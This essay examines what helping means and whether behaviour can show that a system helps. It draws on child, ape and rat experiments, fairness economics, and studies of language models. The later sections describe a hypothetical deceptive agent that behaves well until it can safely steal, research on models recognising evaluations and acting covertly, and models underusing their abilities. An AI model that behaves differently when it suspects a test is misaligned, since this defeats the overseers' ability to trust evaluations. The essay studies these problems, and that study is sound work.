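Researchers can also study what infants expect a helper to do. In *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2025) showed 12-month-olds an animated agent that had to go the long way round a wall to reach a strawberry. When a second agent was present, it moved an obstacle so that the first could take a short cut. The researchers then changed the layout to see whether a less useful intervention would surprise the infants, who tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations.

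In one experiment, the helper could open either of two doors with the same effort, and one led to a shorter path. Infants looked for about 18 seconds when the helper opened that door and 21 when it opened the other. In another experiment, the helper moved either an obstacle in another agent's way or one that blocked nothing. The infants looked for about 16 seconds in each case.

The researchers summarised these results with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a hypothesis and its rival. A value above 1 would favour the hypothesis that infants expected the more useful action. The two experiments gave 0.54 and 0.11, so the second result was about nine times more probable if infants had no such expectation. Each experiment had only 24 infants. However, the scenes were not too hard to follow, because infants looked at the agent being helped for much longer when it took a pointless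 detour than when it went straight to the strawberry (Bayes factor about 324).

Infants might still have a simpler idea of helping, and the earlier review describes two candidates. In the first, helping means enabling someone to reach a goal, however much or little trouble it saves them. In the second, helping is a joint action in which two agents pursue the same goal efficiently, so an infant needn't think of one as having a goal about the other's goal. The first idea would explain why infants were indifferent between the two doors, since either let the other agent through. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* suggests that children have begun to consider difficulty by 16 months, when they prefer someone who helps push a boulder up a steeper hill.

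Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues then asked 64 Hungarian-speaking three-year-olds which of two characters had helped a third. The children watched a green character that wanted an apple while the two others each moved a rock. In one scene, one character moved a rock that was blocking the short path, and the other moved an irrelevant rock. The children picked the character that cleared the path in 61.4% of their answers. In a second scene, the other character moved its rock into the way, and the children picked the helper in 64.1% of their answers. Both figures were above chance, although the first only barely.

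This is one of the few experiments in which people judged the word "help" itself. In the scene with the irrelevant rock, 33 of the 64 children first said that both characters had helped. The experimenter had to press them to pick one, so the final answers don't show that many children initially accepted two helpers. Only four children first said that both had helped when the other character blocked the path. The researchers suggest that children may apply "help" to anyone who does no harm. Alternatively, the children may have thought the character with the irrelevant rock was trying to help, since it too had looked at the apple before it moved the rock.

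The same children did not help very efficiently themselves. When they could move one of two rocks to let the green character reach a single apple, 58.7% opened the shorter path. When there was an apple behind each rock, 45.3% opened the way to the nearer one. Neither figure was reliably different from chance. Either choice still gave the character an apple it could not otherwise have reached, so children who chose the longer path were helping too.

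It is also unclear whether children of this age compare what happened with what would have happened, as Wu and colleagues think adults do. *Probing counterfactual thinking without counterfactual language* (Rose, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which children heard about a granny who drops two things, each caught by a different character, and were asked whom she should thank. The researchers conclude that children may be capable of genuine counterfactual thinking by about age five, and that younger children can solve some such tasks by imagining what might happen next. The three-year-olds could have identified the helper that way, because the video ended before the green character set off.

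### A measure of kindness

Economists have studied a related judgment by observing how people treat those who have been kind or unkind to them. Matthew Rabin, in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993), proposed a formula for how kind one player is to another. It compares what the other player gets with what she could have got. In a two-player game, it is:

kindness = (her payoff − her equitable payoff) / (her highest possible payoff − her lowest possible payoff)

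The payoffs are those the first player thinks he is choosing between, given what he expects the second player to do. Her equitable payoff is halfway between the highest and lowest she could get, leaving out outcomes in which one player could do better without the other doing worse. If nothing he can do affects her payoff, his kindness is zero.

For example, a dealer expects the player to open box 1. He can put a token worth 1 to her in that box, or leave it on the table. Suppose first that moving it takes him 1 unit of effort. Neither outcome is wasteful, because each is better for one of them, so her equitable payoff is 0.5. Moving the token has a kindness of (1 − 0.5) / 1 = 0.5, and leaving it has a kindness of −0.5.

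If moving the token takes him no effort, leaving it is wasteful, because she could have it at no loss to him. Her equitable payoff therefore rises to 1, so moving the token has a kindness of 0 and leaving it has a kindness of −1. The kindness values are the same if he earns a commission that more than makes up for his effort.

| Dealer | His gain from moving the token | Kindness of moving it | Kindness of leaving it |
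|---|---|---|---|
| Has to make an effort | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Has nothing at stake | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Earns a commission of 3, less effort of 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

By this measure, a favour that requires no sacrifice is not kind, but withholding it is very unkind. That may be too harsh on the dealer with nothing at stake. The dealer on commission has zero kindness, yet he helps the player and leaves her as well off as the other two dealers do, so kindness and help are different.

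The formula also fits the praise and blame in Knobe's stories, if we treat the people who live in the affected environment as the other player. When the programme benefits both them and the chairman, refusing it would be wasteful, so his approval has a kindness of 0. When it enriches him at their expense, his approval has a kindness of −0.5. Someone who does only what suits him therefore gets little credit for good side effects but is blamed for bad ones. This suggests that people can judge the chairman so differently without being confused about his mind, though it doesn't explain why they use the word "intentionally" as they do.

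### Eight for me and two for you

Rabin's idea implies that people will respond differently to the same treatment depending on what else the other person could have done. Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested this in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003) with a version of the ultimatum game. A proposer chose one of two ways to divide ten points with a responder, who could accept the division or reject it and leave both with nothing. One option always gave the proposer eight points and the responder two. The researchers varied the other option and recorded how often responders rejected the eight-two split.

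| The proposer's other option (proposer / responder) | Rejections of the 8 / 2 offer | Kindness of the 8 / 2 offer by Rabin's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 / 5 | 44.4% | −0.5 |
| 2 / 8 | 26.7% | −0.5 |
| 8 / 2 (no real choice) | 18% | 0 |
| 10 / 0 | 8.9% | 0.5 |

The last column assumes that the proposer expects the responder to accept. Rabin designed his formula for games in which both players move at once, so it applies only approximately here. Responders were offered two points in every row, but they were five times as likely to reject them when the proposer could have split the points equally as when he could have kept everything.

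The formula orders the rows correctly, except that it gives the first two the same value. When there are two options and neither is wasteful, it always gives −0.5 to the one that is worse for the other player. The responders treated the two rows differently, and seem to have been more forgiving when the proposer could have been kinder only by taking the smaller share himself. Some also rejected the offer when he had no choice, so they must have objected to the unequal division itself, or to being worse off than he was.

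Sally Blount's *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (1995) asked participants for the smallest share of $10 they would accept, and varied the source of the offer. The average minimum was $2.91 when participants believed the offer came from the person who would keep the rest, $2.08 when they believed it came from a third person with nothing at stake, and $1.20 when they believed it came from a chance device. A participant with these average minimums would reject $2 from the person who would keep the rest but accept it from the device.

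Both experiments concern offers that people might resent, so they are better evidence about unkindness than about help. A later experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, published in 2008, also covered generosity. One player could give points to another or take them away, and the other could then give up points to reward or punish the first. When dice determined the first player's move, people punished losses less and rewarded gifts less. This fits Seneca's view of rivers and, like that view, leaves open whether a gift decided by dice helped.

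### The question nobody put to them

Judgments like these are good evidence for some claims about helping, because a definition of the ordinary word has to fit how competent speakers use it. If nearly everyone said that the football defender helped the attacker, it would be hard to argue that "help" always requires an intention. If people disagreed, the pattern of their disagreement could show whether the word has more than one use.

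Wu and colleagues' game would be a good way to test whether people think helping requires an intention. An experimenter could program one blue player that knocks a box out of red's way while pursuing its own goal, and another that tries to help but gets in the way. Separate groups could judge whether blue helped red, whether it tried to, and whether red owes it any thanks. To separate an effect from an act, the experimenter could also ask people to choose between "what blue did helped red" and "blue helped red". If people accepted only the first sentence for the blue player that moved the box while pursuing its own goal, that would support an intention requirement for acts of helping. It would also explain why using "help" for unintended benefits seems natural.

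But even a unanimous answer would not settle everything in dispute. Observers can get the facts wrong, for instance by overestimating how much red needed blue, and so misjudge whether blue helped. Their answers also depend on their purpose. A person deciding whom to thank may reasonably consider intentions, while one deciding whether to repeat a treatment may consider only results. A machine's designer has to decide which of these matters for its users, and can't find that out by counting how many people would call it helpful.

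## Whether behaviour alone can show that a system is helping

Once a designer has decided what counts as helping, she still has to find out whether her machine helps. The simplest evidence is a record of what the machine has done. She can also intervene and see how it reacts. If she could run every possible experiment, she would know its complete strategy, including what it would do in situations that never arise. She can also examine its internal workings, such as a program's code or a brain's activity.

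Whether any of this is enough depends on what the player wants to tell apart. Besides Dealers A, B and C, three other dealers would all pass as helpers on an ordinary day. A hired dealer gets the player what she wants for a commission. A deceptive dealer does the same until it can safely steal her winnings. A caring dealer wants her to have whatever she wants.

| Evidence | Dealers A, B and C | Hired, deceptive and caring dealers |
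|---|---|---|
| Conduct so far | Separates them only if her choices and her goal have both changed | Separates them only if the commission has lapsed and a safe chance to steal has come up |
| Conduct under interventions | Separates them, by changing her strategy and then her goal | Exposes the hired dealer when the pay stops, but the deceptive dealer only if it thinks the chance to steal is real |
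| Complete strategy | Separates them | Separates them, but leaves open what any of them wants |
| Internal workings | Separate them, if we can interpret what we find | Could expose a plan to steal before the dealer acts on it, if we can interpret what we find |

### What a record leaves open

Past behaviour can sometimes provide the same evidence as an experiment. If the player has often switched boxes and the token has not followed her, her dealer is probably not Dealer B. But changes that nobody arranged tend to happen together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Suppose she bets on losing only on Sundays, when the casino also pays the dealer no commission. If her dealer is less useful on Sundays, we cannot tell from the record whether it failed to notice her new goal or stopped trying because it was not paid.

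Even a long record of a competent system's behaviour may not be enough to predict its next decision. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine an AI that knows how patients do on each of two treatments and recommends whichever works more often. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two theories of how blood pressure affects the disease fit the record perfectly, but they give different predictions for the new patients.

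| Share of patients who do well | In the record | New patients, by one theory | New patients, by the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Injection | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The AI may have learned either theory, so we can't predict which treatment it will recommend. Some records do let us rule out a decision. Bellot and colleagues derive a condition for when this is possible, and it is easier to meet if the new circumstances were already common. But they also prove that nobody can infer from observed behaviour alone whether an AI believes its decisions are harmful. So if a helper must at least foresee the benefit, a record of behaviour isn't enough to show that a system is helping.

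### The same pen, dropped or thrown

Experiments with children and animals deal with this problem by changing one thing at a time. In *Altruistic helping in human infants and young chimpanzees* (2006), Warneken and Tomasello had 18-month-olds watch an adult have various kinds of trouble. In one task, he dropped a pen by accident and couldn't reach it, while in the matching control he threw it down on purpose. A child who simply likes fetching things should pick it up both times.

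*Children helping Strangers* (2007), a short summary of the study, reports that 22 of the 24 children helped in at least one task. In six of the ten tasks, they helped significantly more often than in the control. Three young chimpanzees also took part and helped reliably when the task involved reaching. Warneken says "It's not like fetch with a dog" in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *hardwired to help*.

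This is close to a goal-swap test, because the pen ends up on the floor either way and only the adult's goal changes. It is good evidence that the children responded to what he wanted. Warneken and Tomasello also infer an altruistic motivation, which is a stronger claim. Nobody praised or rewarded the children, so they were not helping to get an immediate reward. But a child who enjoys joining in with adults would also pick up the dropped pen. Kopp and colleagues report similar results from Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru, which make the finding more general but do not establish what motivated the children.

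*Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* describes an experiment in which 36 chimpanzees and 36 infants could each hand an object to an unfamiliar person. The researchers separately varied whether the person reached for the object and whether the person offered a reward. A helper who wants a reward, like the hired dealer, should respond to the offer, while a helper who responds to goals should respond to the reaching. Both species handed over the object more often when the person reached for it, and the reward made no difference.

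### Which tool does she need?

Reaching is also a request, and an animal could learn to answer requests without understanding what they are for. Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka (2009), in *Chimpanzees Help Each Other upon Request*, put pairs of chimpanzees in adjacent booths, where each had the tool the other needed, a stick or a straw. The chimpanzees passed tools more readily when their partner begged for them.

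In 2012, the same researchers gave each helper seven objects to choose from, while the partner needed either a stick or a straw. Helpers chose the right tool when they could see the partner's situation. When a screen blocked their view, they still responded to requests but no longer picked the right tool. Partners made requests in both conditions, so the requests can't explain the correct choices. Choosing the right tool from several objects is better evidence of responding to another's goal than handing over the only object available.

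*The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees* (Tennie, Jensen and Call, 2016) reports less encouraging results. The experiment gave the same action opposite effects in two groups of chimpanzees. In one group, it released a box of food for a partner, and in the other, it stopped the partner from getting food. The chimpanzees acted regardless of the effect, as Dealer A would. Tennie and colleagues suggest that some apparent help in earlier studies was a by-product of the tasks.

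Melis, Engelmann and Warneken (2018), in *Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct*, object that the chimpanzees may not have understood the apparatus. An animal that doesn't understand how its action affects its partner will behave the same way whether or not it cares about the partner. Jensen, Tennie and Call (2018), in *Reply to ‘Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct’*, accept that this may be true of their first experiment but deny that it is true of their second.

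Rewarding the helper is one way to check its understanding. Nolte and Call (2021), in *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos*, tested six pairs of apes in two versions of a tool-passing task. The helper gained nothing in one version, and in the other it got a reward only if it passed the correct tool. Apart from one mother, who gave her daughter a tool twice in the unrewarded version, the chimpanzees passed no tools in either. Since they did not pass tools even when they stood to gain, their failure to do so without a reward is weak evidence of indifference. All the pairs of female bonobos sometimes passed a tool without a reward, and did so consistently when there was a reward.

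### Why a rat opens the door

Rats will open the door of a small tube to let out a trapped cage-mate. *Animal empathy reconsidered* describes a version of this experiment in which a hungry rat first frees its cage-mate and then shares some chocolate with it. The rat may want its cage-mate to be free. It may also want company, find the other rat's distress unpleasant, or have learned to like opening doors.

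If rats just like opening doors, they should open an empty tube as readily as one that holds another rat. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) first trained rats to open the door and measured how quickly they opened it when the tube was empty. The rats opened it more often and sooner when it held a cage-mate. But *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* found that after a series of releases, rats kept opening the tube when it was empty. Their performance also improved over time, as learned habits do. A rat might therefore start opening the tube for one reason and continue for another.

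Experimenters can test whether rats release cage-mates for company by preventing contact afterwards. *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* reports that rats keep releasing cage-mates under these conditions. Rats also opened a door for a companion in a pool of water, but not when the pool was dry. Company was available in both cases, so it can't have been the only reason they opened the door.

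The same paper describes rats given midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety. They stopped releasing cage-mates but still opened the tube for chocolate, so they were able to work the door. This suggests that release depends on the free rat's own distress. The drug may have stopped the rat from caring about its trapped cage-mate, or it may have given the rat the calm it would otherwise have sought by opening the door. In the second case, the rat resembles the dealer who moves a token for a tip. It may intend the release, but as a means to its own relief.

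The trapped animal may also not need rescuing. In *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*, Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues (2024) locked hamsters in a tube for 15 minutes at a time. The hamsters still spent more time near the tube than expected by chance, and they kept going in. This counts against the rescue explanation, but an animal that returns to an open tube may still dislike being locked in one. The result also can't explain why rats open a door for a companion in water but not for one in a dry pool.

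### A caring dealer or a failed saboteur

Each of these experiments adds a little to what we know of an animal's strategy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what would follow if we already knew the complete strategy, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They wrote about a machine trying to learn what a person wants, but the argument applies equally to a person trying to learn what a machine wants.

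They divide an agent into two parts. The reward function R scores each action in each situation. The planner p is the procedure that turns those scores into a strategy π, with all its skill and all its mistakes:

π = p(R)

We can observe a system's policy π but not its planner p or reward function R, and many pairs of p and R produce the same π. Suppose the player always opens box 1. The caring dealer scores 1 when the player gets what she wants and −1 when she doesn't, and it chooses the action with the higher score. A saboteur has the opposite scores, but it is so bad at getting what it wants that it always chooses the action with the lower score, so it acts the same way as the caring dealer.

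| What she wants | Where the token goes | Caring dealer's score | Saboteur's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token | Box 1 | 1 | −1 |
| The token | Box 2 | −1 | 1 |
| The empty box | Box 1 | −1 | 1 |
| The empty box | Box 2 | 1 | −1 |

When she wants the token, the caring dealer uses box 1 because 1 is more than −1. The saboteur also uses box 1, because its own score is lower there. When she bets on losing, both switch to box 2, so she gets what she wants every time from either dealer.

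Guaranteeing her success wouldn't distinguish the caring dealer from the saboteur either. Suppose that the caring dealer loses half a point for the effort of moving the token. If she would succeed anyway, it would score 0.5 for moving the token and 1 for leaving it, so it would leave the token. The saboteur would score −0.5 for moving it and −1 for leaving it, and would also leave it because it always chooses the lower score.

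Unlike the deceptive dealer, the failed saboteur would not harm her in any situation. The deceptive dealer would steal from her in some situation, so its complete strategy differs from the caring dealer's.

The same strategy could also come from a dealer that values nothing and follows a rule by rote, or from one that values making exactly the placements the rule prescribes. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any strategy and any reward function, some planner would produce that strategy from that reward function. This ambiguity could badly mislead a machine that is trying to help a person. If the machine concluded that the player wanted empty boxes and kept failing to find them, it would keep every token from her.

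### Two minus signs

Simplicity gives us almost no reason to prefer the caring dealer to the failed saboteur as an explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Adding two minus signs to the caring dealer's program, one for the scores and one for the choice, turns it into the saboteur's, and adding two more turns it back. So neither program can be much longer than the other.

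Preferring shorter explanations doesn't rule out the dealer that follows a rule by rote either. That dealer's program needs only the strategy and an instruction to follow it. Any other explanation must also contain enough information to produce the strategy, so it can't be much shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann think a sensible account of a human being would be longer, because it has to specify our biases. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can influence how much they will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of their argument is a conjecture, and a dealer built for one task may have no such biases. But the two minus signs add as little length to an explanation of a simple machine as to one of a person.

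Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would exclude the rote dealer, whose reward function is trivial, but not the saboteur, because a minus sign adds almost no complexity to either part.

The better reply is that we never interpret anyone from behaviour alone. People often agree about what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions they did not learn by observation. These "normative assumptions", as they call them, concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. One is that agents usually get what they want when it is within easy reach.

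We can defend this assumption by looking at what we mean by wanting. If we say that a dealer wants the player to lose, we imply that it would make her lose in at least some circumstances. We would hardly call something a want if it could never have this effect. This is still an assumption, but without something like it we could not attribute wants to anyone. A weaker defence is that evolution or training would never produce a failed saboteur. Both select for what a creature does, and this saboteur does nothing that they would select against.

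The defence works only against extreme cases. A dealer that often misplaces the token may be devoted but clumsy, or skilful but half-hearted. Both combinations are common, so the distinction between goals and competence matters here.

### A table with an entry for everything

The rote dealer resembles a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. The machine stores every sensible conversation that could fit into a fixed length of time. To reply, it finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and reads out the next line. Its conversation would be as sensible as a person's, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because its programmers had done all the thinking.

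A dealer could work in the same way. Suppose that in each round, the player states one of two wishes and opens one of two boxes. The dealer's table lists every possible history of the game and gives a placement for each. If the histories include where each token landed, the dealer can also change chutes after someone crosses them, which is where the smaller table discussed earlier failed. The larger table would pass every behavioural test, because its designers have written down the right response to each one.

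A defender of responsiveness should say that the table helps the player. If helping requires an intention, the table doesn't help her, but the people who wrote it may have, just as a cook may help a friend by filling her freezer with labelled meals. If a random-number generator had happened to fill in the same entries, the player would be served just as well, although nobody had ever tried to serve her. It seems right to say that this second table benefits her and that she has nobody to thank.

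Block's example shows that perfect behaviour doesn't guarantee any particular inner workings, but behaviour can still be good evidence of them. Each round of the game can go four ways, so a hundred rounds have 4¹⁰⁰ possible histories. That is about 10⁶⁰, or roughly ten billion for every atom in the Earth, so a real dealer that coped with whatever the player did would almost certainly be working something out, even if we didn't know what.

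### Fixing the outcome for a language model

Some experiments are easy to run on language models, because an experimenter can change the situation by rewriting a sentence. Ward and colleagues turn their definition of intention into a behavioural test of whether a system acts differently once an outcome is guaranteed. The experimenter doesn't need to know the system's beliefs or utilities. They prove that the test agrees with their definition if the system always chooses the best available strategy and changes strategy only when it gains by doing so.

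They first apply the test to a program other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program kept moving right. The goal of getting the coin was therefore not enough to explain its behaviour. A program trained with coins in many places changed course to collect them.

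Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple. In another conversation, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and advised against self-treatment. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical attention.

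These demonstrations use only a few prompts, and the second has another possible explanation. The ambulance guarantees the outcome, but it also changes what advice is appropriate. A program with no interest in the user's survival could have learned that people give different advice in the two situations.

Ward and colleagues describe a case where this problem is more obvious. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. But the added sentence may have alerted it to what the instructions were for, or shifted its priorities from being helpful to avoiding harm. We usually have to tell a language model something to guarantee an outcome for it, and what we say may change its behaviour for some other reason.

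### Not trying or not able

Another group of researchers has tried to separate effort from ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare how well a model does with how well it could have done:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement is slightly wrong. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model measures well enough that it should build an 18 cm tower, but it builds one of only 17 cm, its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. The researchers estimate its ability by asking it to do each part of the task separately.

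Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro's output included a remark that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once before going ahead. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

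This is a sensible way to distinguish a clumsy helper from a half-hearted one. But a model that also held back on the separate parts would lower the estimate of its ability and appear more goal-directed than it was. The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt, and Everitt and colleagues point out that a model may have acquired other goals in training, such as keeping its answers short. A hired dealer and a caring dealer could both score 1 for getting the player her tokens.

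Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want this piece or any piece, and may want to eat it now or keep it for later. Likewise, a caring dealer may want the player to be happy tonight or in ten years. They also note that most measures of goal-directedness treat the agent as acting alone. When two agents each try to predict the other, the calculations quickly become unmanageable. This seriously limits the use of such measures for studying helping, which always involves at least two parties.

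Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. That is a good reason not to speak of *the* goal a system has. But once we name two goals and a change that would make them conflict, observers can agree on which one the system pursued.

### When the subject recognises the experiment

An intervention is informative only if the subject responds to it as it would to a real situation. A toddler is unlikely to suspect that an adult dropped a pen as part of an experiment, but a language model may be more likely to suspect a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses the term "evaluation awareness" for cases where cues that a model is being tested affect its reasoning or answers.

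*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute for two versions of the model Claude. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 after an interaction whether it had been a test, it recognised 12.5% of tests. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5%. Yet the share of conversations in which the model brought up the possibility itself fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A model's silence about being tested is therefore poor evidence that it takes the situation to be real. (The question may itself have put the idea into its head, so the higher figures don't show that it had been thinking about tests all along.)

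The same paper describes an experiment in which Schoen and colleagues (2025) took the text a model writes before it answers and added or removed reasoning about evaluation. This changed how often the model acted covertly, so recognising that it is being evaluated can influence what a model does.

The deceptive dealer can use this to escape detection. If it can tell that the casino has staged a chance to steal, it will leave the money alone, much as the hindering agent in Wu and colleagues' game pretended to clear a path. But behaving differently in a test doesn't prove deception. A person may drive more carefully with an examiner in the car and still mean no harm the rest of the time. To find out how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, researchers can make their tests more realistic or study its ordinary use, though ordinary use again gives them only an incomplete record.

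### What we can learn from the inside

Looking inside a system can distinguish between explanations that fit the same act. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker with Bob and stays in with a hand that only one possible hand could beat. Under one program, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is above half. Under another, she judges from Bob's confidence that he has the better hand, and stays in because she wants to flatter him by losing. Reading her program would show which reason she had for staying in.

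That works only if the parts of the program mean what they seem to mean. A programmer can name a variable "chance of winning" even if it tracks something else, and a brain has no labelled variables. The failed saboteur presents a similar difficulty. Suppose we look inside a dealer and find that it counts the player's failures for each placement and chooses the placement with the lowest count. It seems more natural to say that the dealer is trying to prevent her failures than to call it a saboteur that always picks its worst option. Whether a number inside a system represents something the system wants or something it avoids depends on how the system uses the number.

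*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined both kinds of evidence. The researchers gave a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, text maps of small mazes and asked it to reach a goal square. Its behaviour alone was informative. When they placed a useless key in the maze, the model picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. The researchers suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

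They then trained a probe, a small program that tries to read information from a model's internal activity. The best probe identified the contents of about 70% to 76% of the squares. The researchers used it to reconstruct the model's own map of the maze, and on average about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed one. If the reconstruction is accurate, many of the model's mistakes came from a faulty map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. A helper that fails because it has misread the situation is easier to forgive than one that isn't trying, but we often can't tell them apart by behaviour alone.

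But overall, the real maze explained the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed one did. The reconstruction did better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, though that also gives more moves a chance to count as right. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. The researchers tested this by altering the model's internal activity, but its moves changed only when they altered every layer at once, at particular points in the text. They consider the causal connection an open question.

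Probes have also found traces of evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that a probe could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models tested, scoring above 0.7 in each, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such a probe could warn an experimenter that a model is treating a conversation as a test even when the model doesn't say so.

A probe for caring would be harder to build than one for walls. Researchers know where the walls are, but to train a probe for caring they would need examples of systems they already knew to be caring. Rewarding a system whenever a person gets what she wants might not produce such examples, because the CoinRun program learned to run to the right when its trainers rewarded it for reaching the coin.
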